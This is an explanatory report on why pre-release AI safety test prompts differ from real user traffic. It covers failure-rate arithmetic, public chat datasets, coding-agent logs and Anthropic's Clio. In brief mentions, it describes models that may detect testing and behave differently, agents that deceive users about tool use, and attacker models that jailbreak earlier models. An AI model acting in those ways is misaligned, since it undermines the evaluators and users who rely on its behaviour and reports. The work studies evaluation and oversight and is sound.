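# How real user traffic differs from the prompts used in pre-release safety evaluation

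## User traffic and safety tests as two sets of prompts

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests the model's safety on prompts written or selected because they looked likely to cause trouble. Staff, contractors or other models write them, or someone picks them out of old conversations. After release, the model receives whatever people and programs send it. Most of those messages are more mundane than the test prompts, and they also differ in subject, language, length and form. A pre-release safety score therefore measures how the model behaves on prompts unlike most of those it receives in use. This matters because people act on the scores. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that regulators have begun to treat such tests as the main empirical basis for their decisions.

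### Prompts, turns and graders

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The text someone sends it is a prompt. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A conversation is a series of turns, and the model usually still has access to the earlier ones when it produces the next reply.

The company behind an AI product usually places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation, and these can change safety results considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless through the programming interface (API) with no system prompt. On the company's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The rate of harmful replies was therefore about eleven times as high through the API (5.33% against 0.47%),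 though the model was the same. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects were slightly more common on the consumer site, at 0.34% against 0% through the API.

People can't read millions of replies, so companies rely mostly on classifiers and graders to judge them, and both make mistakes. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "possibly breaks the rule on weapons" and "fine". Companies run classifiers on live traffic, and a message is flagged when a classifier marks it as a possible violation. A grader is a language model with written instructions for deciding whether a reply shows a defined kind of failure.

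### What happens in a safety evaluation

In the simplest kind of safety evaluation, testers assemble a fixed set of prompts, run each one through the new model, have a grader judge every reply, and compute the share that passed. They compare it with earlier models' scores. Companies publish the results in a system card, a document released alongside the model.

Anthropic's tests are a typical example. One set contains single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A second set covers the same areas and languages with harmless requests that sound sensitive, to catch a model that refuses too much. For longer conversations, the company's policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, objective and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages turn by turn. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

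OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations representative of difficult examples from real traffic. OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, after those models had come close to the top score on an earlier, easier set. The test therefore gets harder as the models improve, so a score of 95% may reflect quite different behaviour from one year to the next.

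Both companies ran these tests without the extra safeguards, such as live classifiers, used in the finished product. So even if the prompts matched real traffic exactly, the failure rate would apply only to the model itself, and users would probably see fewer harmful replies than that rate implies.

### Stress tests and frequency estimates

Developers run such tests to find out whether anyone can make the model fail, and on what (a stress test), and how often it will fail once people are using it (a frequency estimate). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the two goals as intertwined in current practice, with the same evaluations used for both.

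Software engineers had already drawn this line for conventional programs. Frankl and colleagues gave the two activities the names "debug testing" and "operational testing", according to *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019). A debug tester tries to find as many bugs as possible, however seldom they would show up in use. An operational tester cares most about the bugs that users will meet often. The technical difference, as *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) puts it for self-driving cars, is whether the test cases come from the "operational profile", meaning the actual distribution of inputs in use. (The same paper adds that operational testing can sometimes beat directed testing even at finding bugs, so the division of labour is less clean than the names suggest.)

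A deliberately skewed set of prompts suits a stress test. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for an attack in one conversation out of ten million. A random sample of a million conversations would miss that failure about nine times in ten. A tester who writes a few hundred requests on the subject is much more likely to find it, and one reproducible failure shows that the model can produce such a reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends targeted tests for rare and severe risks for this reason. OpenAI does not expect its own method, which relies on representative samples of traffic, to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

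The same skew makes a frequency estimate unreliable unless someone corrects for it. Kaur explains why using two distributions, Q for test prompts and P for prompts in deployment. If a model produces no harmful reply to 520 prompts drawn independently from Q, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on Q is below 0.57%. The tester can't yet say anything about the failure rate on P, because all the model's failures might be on kinds of prompts that are rare in Q but make up most of P. Estimating that rate from the test requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related, which the test result does not provide.

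A bad score is just as hard to translate into a failure rate in real traffic. OpenAI warns in its system card that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic", so a 5% error rate there does not mean that one chat in twenty goes wrong. Comparisons between models also need some care. In one of OpenAI's tests, the prompts came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, that is, to make them produce content they were trained to refuse. Two earlier models score lower on that test than the new one. Some of that gap may be real progress, but some of it arises because prompts aimed at one model's weak points tend to make its successor look better.

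### The overall failure rate as a weighted sum

A little arithmetic makes the problem exact. Divide all turns into kinds of request, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let pₖ be the share of real traffic that belongs to kind k, and fₖ the share of those turns in which the model fails. Then

overall failure rate = Σ pₖ × fₖ

where Σ means "add up over all kinds". A test set has the same structure with different weights. If qₖ is the share of test prompts of kind k, the failure rate on the test is Σ qₖ × fₖ. The people who built the test chose the q's, often without any reference to the p's.

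Suppose ordinary requests make up 99% of traffic and sensitive requests make up the other 1%. The old model fails on 0.05% of ordinary requests and 2% of sensitive ones. The developer then trains a new model that fails on only 1% of sensitive requests, but the training also raises the failure rate on ordinary requests to 0.08%.

| Kind of request (invented figures) | Turns per 100,000 | Failures, old model | Failures, new model |
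|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 49.5 | 79.2 |
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| All | 100,000 | 69.5 | 89.2 |

The new model fails 28% more often in use than the old one, even though its failure rate on a test made only of sensitive prompts is 1% rather than 2%. Even with no sensitive failures at all, it would still produce 79.2 failures per 100,000 turns, more than the old model's total. Halving the sensitive failures prevents only ten failures per 100,000 turns, and a rise in the ordinary failure rate from 0.05% to just over 0.06% is enough to cancel that gain.

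Ordinary prompts produce too few failures for a test of modest size to tell the two models apart. Among 1,000 ordinary prompts, the old model would fail 0.5 times on average and the new one 0.8 times. Among 1,000 sensitive prompts, the expected counts are 20 and 10. A tester who can run only a few thousand prompts therefore learns much more from each sensitive one. This is a good reason to use sensitive prompts, but it also means that failures on ordinary prompts, which make up the larger part of the total, can go unmeasured.

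One apparent remedy is to keep the skewed test and reweight its results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, proposes multiplying the share of test prompts in a category that a model does not refuse by that category's prevalence in real conversations. The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from a published benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts, and self-harm made up 0.05% of the conversations, which gives about 1 unrefused request per 100,000. It refused 84.8% of sexual content prompts, and sexual content made up 5.93% of the conversations, which gives about 900 per 100,000. (The paper prints about 120, which does not match its own formula.) The rate of unrefused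 prompts is about seven times as high for sexual content as for self-harm on the benchmark, and about 800 times as high after weighting.

Reweighting clearly improves on raw scores, but some of its inputs are doubtful. It counts every reply that is not a refusal as a failure, although a good answer to someone who mentions self-harm is often not a refusal. It also applies the failure rate from curated prompts to real prompts in the same category, which may be much easier. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case even a well-matched prompt gives the wrong fₖ. Finally, reweighting cannot supply failure rates for categories that were not tested. In the invented example, the damage came from ordinary requests, and a test with no ordinary prompts would leave that row of the table without a failure rate.

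### Harmful requests, harmful replies and harm in the world

Studies count different things under similar names. A harmful request is a message requesting something the rules forbid. A harmful reply is one that breaks a rule, and the harmful-output rate is the share of turns with such a reply. Harm in the world is the resulting harm to a person, such as an injury, a theft, or a bad medical decision.

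Harmful requests, bad model behavior and actual harm do not always occur together. A model can refuse a harmful request, in which case the request is counted but there is no harmful reply. It can also fail without a harmful request. Williams and colleagues track forbidden content but also misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, which can happen during an innocent task. A published recipe for something dangerous may add nothing to what the reader already knew. Someone may also be hurt by a confident wrong answer that no classifier flags.

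Counts of harmful requests usually rest on flags, which are weak evidence of bad intent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the company said it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, so this figure does not measure the share of users with bad intent.

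Counts of unsafe replies depend heavily on the grader. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored replies to one set of prompts using the methods of five benchmarks. The set's own method put the unsafe share at 0.97, while the other four gave about 0.45, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.12. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as unsafe. Anthropic describes its model declining to name a drug dose for injection, then explaining in detail how to make an injection safer. The company's deliberately strict grading can mark such a reply as a failure, while another grader might call it harm reduction.

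Failure rates also depend on whether they count prompts or replies. Kaur discusses an old Anthropic disclosure about Claude 2, in which the model gave a reply worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the disclosure does not give the number of bad replies. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per reply, which is the more relevant rate for use because users receive individual replies.

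Harm is the hardest thing to measure, and safety tests mostly don't measure it. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve actual harm, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between more and less severe failures. The invented example also ignores severity, since it counts a made-up citation and a working poison recipe as one failure each. If the ordinary failures were trivial and the sensitive ones grave, the new model could fail more often and still do less damage. Evidence from real use can fill some of this gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. That finding doesn't show what patients did with the answers.

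### Dimensions of difference

The "kinds of request" in the formula can be grouped by purpose, harm category, language, form or time, and a test set may match real traffic closely on one of these dimensions but poorly on another. Purpose is what the person wants, such as code, a story or a weapon. Harm category is the rule that a request or reply might break. Language matters because a model can be safer in one language than in another. Form covers the length of a message, the number of turns before it and whether the model only writes replies or also uses tools. Time matters because people change what they ask for as models improve, while a fixed test set stays the same.

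## Public records of real conversations

Comparing safety tests with real traffic requires a record of that traffic, but AI companies publish almost none of their users' conversations as raw text. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to commercial competition, and users' privacy is another obvious reason. Researchers have therefore run their own free chatbots and published the logs. The two best-known collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contain about a million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses. These users all chose a free research chatbot, so they are not a typical sample of AI users.

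### Two free chatbots

The WildChat conversations come from two chatbots that Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, hosted on Hugging Face Spaces, a site for AI demos. One used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4, which was then available in ChatGPT only with a paid subscription. Ai2 didn't require an account or personal details. Visitors did have to consent twice to the collection and public release of their conversations (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). The main release, WildChat-1M, has about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected from April 2023 to May 2024.

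LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 chat models, collected between April and August 2023 from a website that Zheng and colleagues already ran for trying out and ranking models. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses. Visitors could talk to a single model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models they chose. The side-by-side formats were called Chatbot Arena, and the group kept people coming back by publishing a ranking of the models. The site was free and needed no registration, and visitors consented by accepting its terms of use.

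Nearly half of the conversations (490,712) are with one model, Vicuna-13B, which was much weaker than GPT-4. Only 7,304 are with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are still valuable because another model can answer them. This works well for opening messages, but later messages are partly reactions to Vicuna's replies. A user who spent three turns correcting Vicuna might have had nothing to correct in a better answer.

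### From server logs to conversations

Both teams processed their logs before release, and each step can change what a later researcher counts.

Ai2 had to assemble the WildChat conversations from separate records, which it matched by message history, IP address and request headers (technical details that a browser sends with each request). If someone's IP address changes mid-conversation, for example because they leave home with their phone, one long conversation may be recorded as two short ones that appear to come from different users.

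IP addresses are an unreliable way to count people. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined WildChat-4.8M, an enlarged release that runs to July 2025. They classed an address as probably belonging to a shared network if it had more than 161 conversations or spanned more than three countries, states or languages. Only 3,099 of about 1.83 million addresses met these criteria, but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Nearly 95% of WildChat users have just one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), but some of them are surely the same people on new connections.

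Ai2 used software to redact personal data from WildChat-1M and kept the conversations, whereas Zheng and colleagues tried to delete every conversation containing personal data from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Deletion probably removed CVs, letters and medical questions most often, so LMSYS-Chat-1M is likely to have too few of them. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) found placeholders for names in 28.2% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, compared with redaction marks in 0.8% of WildChat-1M conversations. A developer who sends such prompts to a new model is testing it on text that no user typed, and the placeholders may reveal that the prompt comes from a dataset.

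Automatic language detection is unreliable on rare languages and mixed text. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 65 for the same dataset. When Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues checked 2,000 doubtful classifications in programming sessions for *SWE-chat* (2026), most errors came from prompts that mixed code with English. A researcher who keeps only conversations labeled as English may therefore lose some programming requests.

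Both teams also tagged messages with OpenAI's moderation classifier. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that it had missed, so they expect the true number to be higher than the number tagged. These errors matter more when a team deletes whatever a classifier flags. LMSYS-Chat-1M still has its flagged conversations, but the public copy of WildChat-4.8M lacks 1.54 million "toxic" ones, about a third of the collection, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Anyone who uses that copy to estimate how common harmful requests are will mostly be counting those the filter missed.

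### Who used them, and for what

Ai2 says that its chatbots mostly attracted developers and other people connected to IT. Zheng and colleagues say that most visitors to the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Both collections therefore probably contain too much programming and too few everyday questions. The users were also unusually practised. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's most active ones.

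Free access to a paid model attracts heavy users, including people who connect their own software to it. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. One such opening, found in 200,698 conversations, gives instructions for a chatbot called Zexy in a chat group for the game Blockman Go. The most common openings mostly appear after September 2024, so they affect WildChat-1M less, although one popular set of instructions for writing image prompts is older.

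It isn't obvious that researchers should delete all this traffic, because programs are real users of these systems too. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept duplicates to reflect the real distribution. But Zexy's share of WildChat depends on what one person or a small group decided to build, so there is no reason to expect the same share elsewhere. Cleaning can also remove most of a dataset. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports starting with 1,016,665 English conversations after exact duplicates and overlap with WildChat-1M were removed. A filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences then removed 768,835 of them, probably including some that only shared a common way of asking for something.

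Users can't lose an account for breaking the rules on a site that has no accounts. Ai2 suspects that anonymity encouraged conversations that people would avoid on platforms that require registration, which would raise sexual and rule-breaking requests above their usual share. If so, the 5.93% prevalence of sexual content that Yu and colleagues took from WildChat for their reweighting may be too high for ordinary ChatGPT use.

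People testing a model also ask for different things than people with a job to finish. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and considers WildChat closer to real needs. LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore probably has more riddles, trick questions and attempts to break the model than ordinary use would produce. The paper attributes the difference to visitors ranking two answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the release also includes single-model chats. Perhaps many of the people in those chats were also just trying out the models.

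Consent probably has the opposite effect to anonymity. Someone who has just agreed to publication may keep quiet about an illness, a divorce or an employer's documents. Yan and colleagues add that people who know researchers are watching tend to behave more respectably. It is unclear which effect is larger, and this may depend on the subject. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about twice the rate in the shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, so the consent notices didn't keep out everything objectionable. They may still have discouraged people from asking about private fears, such as a lump they had found.

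Some influences skew the data in an unknown direction. A link in one Reddit forum could bring in hundreds of people with the same hobby. Depending on the forum, the data could then have too much role-play or too much Python.

Suh and Chang's results suggest that adjusting the mix of topics would do little to correct for these differences. They trained a classifier to identify which dataset a conversation came from, using only the user's messages and with the telltale placeholders removed. It separated WildChat-1M from LMSYS-Chat-1M with 78.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then selected subsets with the same mix of tasks, topics and kinds of follow-up, and the same average lengths, and trained a classifier on those. Accuracy fell only to 74.9%, so most of what distinguishes the two sets of messages is not captured by these categories.

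### Later chat collections

WildChat-4.8M adds more than a year of conversations to WildChat-1M and includes newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o and o1. Its public version has 3.2 million conversations, many of which are also in WildChat-1M.

The successor to the LMSYS site released Arena Human Preference 140K, which covers April to July 2025. It has 135,634 records, each a user's vote between two models' answers. Since people can vote several times in one session, treating every record as a separate conversation counts some conversations more than once. *Search Arena* (2025) offers about 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web. Its prompts are on average about a tenth as long as WildChat's, apparently because people used these models to look up current information. So a product's features can change the traffic considerably, even among people who volunteer for such sites.

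Other collections contain conversations that users chose to share. ShareGPT began as a Chrome extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations, and several edited copies circulate. The copy that Suh and Chang used has 76,920 records, and its editors had split long conversations into pieces. ShareGPT probably overrepresents impressive or funny exchanges and underrepresents dull or embarrassing ones.

Yan and colleagues' ShareChat is larger and more recent, with 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude between April 2023 and October 2025. Only 946 of these are with Claude. They found the links through the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They argue that these conversations are more authentic than WildChat's because users had them first and shared them later. This does reduce the effect of being watched, but the sample then depends on which conversations users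 chose to share and which pages were archived. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both ShareChat and WildChat, warns that contrasts between them combine the effects of collection method, geography and model version.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* avoids some of these problems by using complete ChatGPT histories that people obtained under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But it includes only people with at least 100 conversations over 90 days, so it leaves out casual users.

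### Logs of coding agents

Public logs of agentic use are newer, and the large ones from 2025 and 2026 concern programming. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues collect sessions from developers who install a logging tool from the company Entire.io and who publish the logs alongside their code. By September 2026, the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls (actions such as editing a file or running a command).

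These developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. More seriously for safety research, a session may never reach the dataset if the developer discards the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the average success rating, which is 73.2 out of 100 for the recorded sessions, would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were missing and each deserved a zero. Sessions in which an agent did something alarming are presumably more likely than most to be missing.

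*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from an earlier version of SWE-chat with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files. The SpecStory sessions go back to September 2024, but they too are available only because developers saved and published them.

For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Developers did not need to opt in, because GitHub shows shortened logs of its cloud agents' work on public projects. The researchers downloaded the detailed logs through the API of Copilot, GitHub's AI service. They kept failed sessions, which makes AgentLogs the better source for studying what goes wrong. It has little variety of agents, since GitHub's Copilot agent carried out 98.8% of the recorded runs, and it leaves out private code and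 projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like").

Even in a complete log, a change in how sessions are recorded can look like a change in use. Between November 24 and December 8, 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions in AgentLogs were review requests, which are rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded code reviews as agent sessions. If so, most of the apparent surge in use came from that change in recording.

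The table lists the main collections. "Users" means IP addresses where the table gives a number.

| Collection | Size | Dates | Models | Users | Consent | Known or likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 1.04 million conversations | Apr 2023–May 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | 204,736 | Two-step opt-in | Technical, anonymous users |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | Apr–Aug 2023 | 25, nearly half Vicuna-13B | 210,479 | Terms of use | Hobbyists testing models |
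| WildChat-4.8M (public copy) | 3.2 million conversations | 2023–Jul 2025 | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1-mini and o1 | 1.83 million | Opt-in | Automated templates; "toxic" chats removed |
| Arena 140K | 135,634 votes | Apr–Jul 2025 | Many, in pairs | Unknown | Terms of use | People comparing models; repeated sessions |
| ShareGPT | About 77,000 records in one copy | Varies by copy | ChatGPT | Unknown | User shared the chat | Chats that users wanted to show |
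| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | Five companies' chatbots | Unknown | User made the link public | Shared and archived chats only |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | 2026 | Mostly Claude Code | Hundreds of developers | Opt-in | Early adopters; abandoned work missing |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions | May 2025–Sep 2026 | Mostly GitHub Copilot's agent | Unknown; 40,565 projects | No opt-in; logs already public | Public code, almost all one agent |

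## How companies analyse private conversations in aggregate

AI companies hold far more real traffic than the public collections contain, and it comes from ordinary customers rather than visitors to a research site. In the companies' large usage studies, a model labelled each conversation and the company published totals. The companies' researchers mostly didn't read the conversations themselves.

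Anthropic's system for analysing conversations in aggregate is called Clio. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for having a model read the conversations. Users share sensitive personal and business information, human reviewers would face repetitive and sometimes distressing material, and millions of messages arrive every day. Anthropic studied traffic partly for safety, because tests before release "can only test for issues we think to look for".

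### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts from a random sample. For their main study of general use, Tamkin and colleagues drew a million Claude.ai conversations from October 17 to 24, 2024, giving each the same chance of selection. To compare languages, they drew random replies and kept the conversation around each one, so conversations with more replies were more likely to be included. The published results cover the free and Pro plans and leave out business and API customers.

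Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, then answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Tamkin and colleagues call the answers "facets". Some facets, like the number of turns, need only a count. A task summary is at most two sentences long, and the instructions forbid names and other proper nouns.

Next, another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups, called clusters. It places k centre points, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Every conversation ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact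 values secret because they would help someone work out how much coordinated misuse could pass without forming a cluster of its own.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that it can choose a name that fits only the cluster. Claude then groups the clusters, over several rounds, under broader headings that an analyst can browse. For example, one WildChat user asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio filed the request under social media captions, then under social media content, and finally under digital marketing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $49.

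Tamkin and colleagues describe the conversations as a continuum rather than separate groups. The borders between clusters are therefore partly arbitrary, and several clusters may describe the same behaviour. The share of conversations in a cluster depends partly on where Clio sets the borders.

### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on 19,476 conversations that they had Claude write on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without knowing the topics, then received the list of topics and assigned each cluster to one. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. Accuracy was 84% on a similar set covering 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material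 and partly to overlap between topics, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Real conversations are probably harder to categorise, since they shift between subjects and come without a correct list of topics. An overall accuracy figure is also a poor guide to accuracy in small categories. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of real traffic and Clio misplaces 6% of conversations. If Clio puts one in sixty of the misplaced conversations in that topic, that adds another 0.1%, and the topic looks about twice as common as it is.

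Human raters also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries of them. Half were chosen at random and half had been flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The raters judged the summary accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors involved long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A safety team may well want summaries to favour harmful requests, but this would make harmful subjects look slightly more common in the totals.

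### Privacy measures

Clio has four safeguards against revealing private details. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to omit these details, and so does the model that describes clusters of conversations. Clio discards clusters with too few separate accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. This includes details that identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

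Tamkin and colleagues measured how much identifying information remained using an automated auditor, a model that rates text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of summaries. No cluster description scored below 4. (The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another.) The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 difficult test cases, so the 1.5% is close to its error rate and should be read as approximate. The result for cluster descriptions matters more, because those are what analysts see. It still doesn't guarantee privacy, since formal privacy methods are hard to apply to free text.

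Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work, without the size threshold or the final audit. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can link these results to individual accounts, though only a few people have access. Anthropic used this version to find a group of accounts that were all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a safety test made of single prompts could not have revealed the abuse.

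### Errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in the classifiers that flag Claude's live traffic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a random sample of 500,000 conversations and gave each a concern score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (needs immediate review). For each cluster, the researchers compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. The classifiers had probably made mistakes in the clusters where the two measures differed.

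The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic's rules forbid tracking people. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and harmless programming questions about security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

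Those percentages aren't exact detection rates, because a cluster's title may not fit every conversation in it. The comparison also assumes Claude's scores are correct. Human ratings of the 200 conversations agreed with them fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.84), but if Claude and the classifiers both miss some kind of harm, this method will too. Even so, the errors are clearly concentrated in certain subjects. A count of flagged messages in real traffic will tend to include too many job applications and too little explicit fiction, and a larger sample will not correct that.

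### Sorting messages into fixed categories

Whereas Clio finds its categories in the data, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, started from a fixed list. The researchers randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, beginning in May 2024, and picked one message from each. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and nobody on the research team saw the text. Language models then labelled each message, with the previous ten messages as context, because a message like "10 more" is hard to interpret alone. One classifier judged whether the message was for work, another chose among 24 topics, and the most detailed one had 333 categories of work activity.

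Fixed categories keep the same definitions from month to month, which makes trends easier to follow than with clusters that Clio redraws on each run. But they can't reveal a topic that isn't on the list. None of the 24 topics is a kind of harm, so a request for a phishing email would presumably count as personal writing. Clio could give phishing its own cluster if enough people asked for such emails. Anthropic now uses both approaches. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude answer set questions, such as whether a conversation was for work, education or personal use.

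Chatterji and colleagues checked their labels against human judgments of public WildChat conversations. In a critical review, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist objects that they used only 149 conversations and that the human judges often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the judges reached 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. Judgments of quality that differ this much hardly provide a standard for checking the model's labels. The topic labels are better supported, though accuracy on WildChat's rather technical users may not carry over to ChatGPT's.

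For safety research, the exclusions are a bigger problem. The study covers only personal plans, and it leaves out people who opted out of having their messages used for training, who gave an age under 18, or who weren't logged in. It also leaves out deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts. If OpenAI banned someone for asking about weapons, the sample contains none of their messages. Harmful requests are therefore probably rarer in the sample than in the traffic ChatGPT received.

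OpenAI has turned the study into a regular publication called Signals. For the first version, it classified 100,000 messages a month with the study's prompts. It added random noise to the counts to limit what anyone could learn about a single message, merged rare work activities into an "other" group, and rounded shares to the nearest tenth of a percent. A use that made up 40 messages per 100,000 would round to zero. The *Signals individual data* now runs to September 2026. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

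### Conversations, messages, users and tokens

The large studies also differ in what they count. Anthropic's Economic Index counts conversations. Its first edition used Clio to analyse about a million conversations from a seven-day period, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). By the June 2026 edition, Anthropic was sampling every day and including sessions with its agents, Cowork and Claude Code, as well as API traffic.

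For *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025, excluding enterprise and education accounts. Automatic classifiers gave each conversation one topic and one intent. The report publishes ranks rather than shares, so readers can't tell how much more common one topic was than another. Microsoft sampled about 144,000 conversations every day, so a conversation on a quiet day counts for more than one on a busy day unless the researchers corrected for this.

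Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages and weight each day by the number of messages sent. They took one message per conversation, so unless they also corrected for length, a chat of fifty messages may count no more than a chat of two on the same day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* instead calculates shares of active users.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. The token count includes both input and output. Chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so long conversations weigh very heavily in the total. Twenty turns of 200 tokens each contain 4,000 tokens of text but add about 42,000 to such a count.

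Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of the conversations. OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters, which in a long prompt may be mostly an app's standing instructions. The study's role-play category also includes everything the classifier labelled as adult content.

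The choice of unit can matter a lot, as in an invented example of a service with ten users. In one week, eight users ask quick questions, one has a single long role-play chat, and one uses a coding agent.

| Use (invented figures) | Users | Conversations | Messages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 8 (80%) | 15 (75%) | 30 (30%) | 15,000 (3%) |
| Role-play | 1 (10%) | 1 (5%) | 60 (60%) | 85,000 (17%) |
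| Coding | 1 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 400,000 (80%) |

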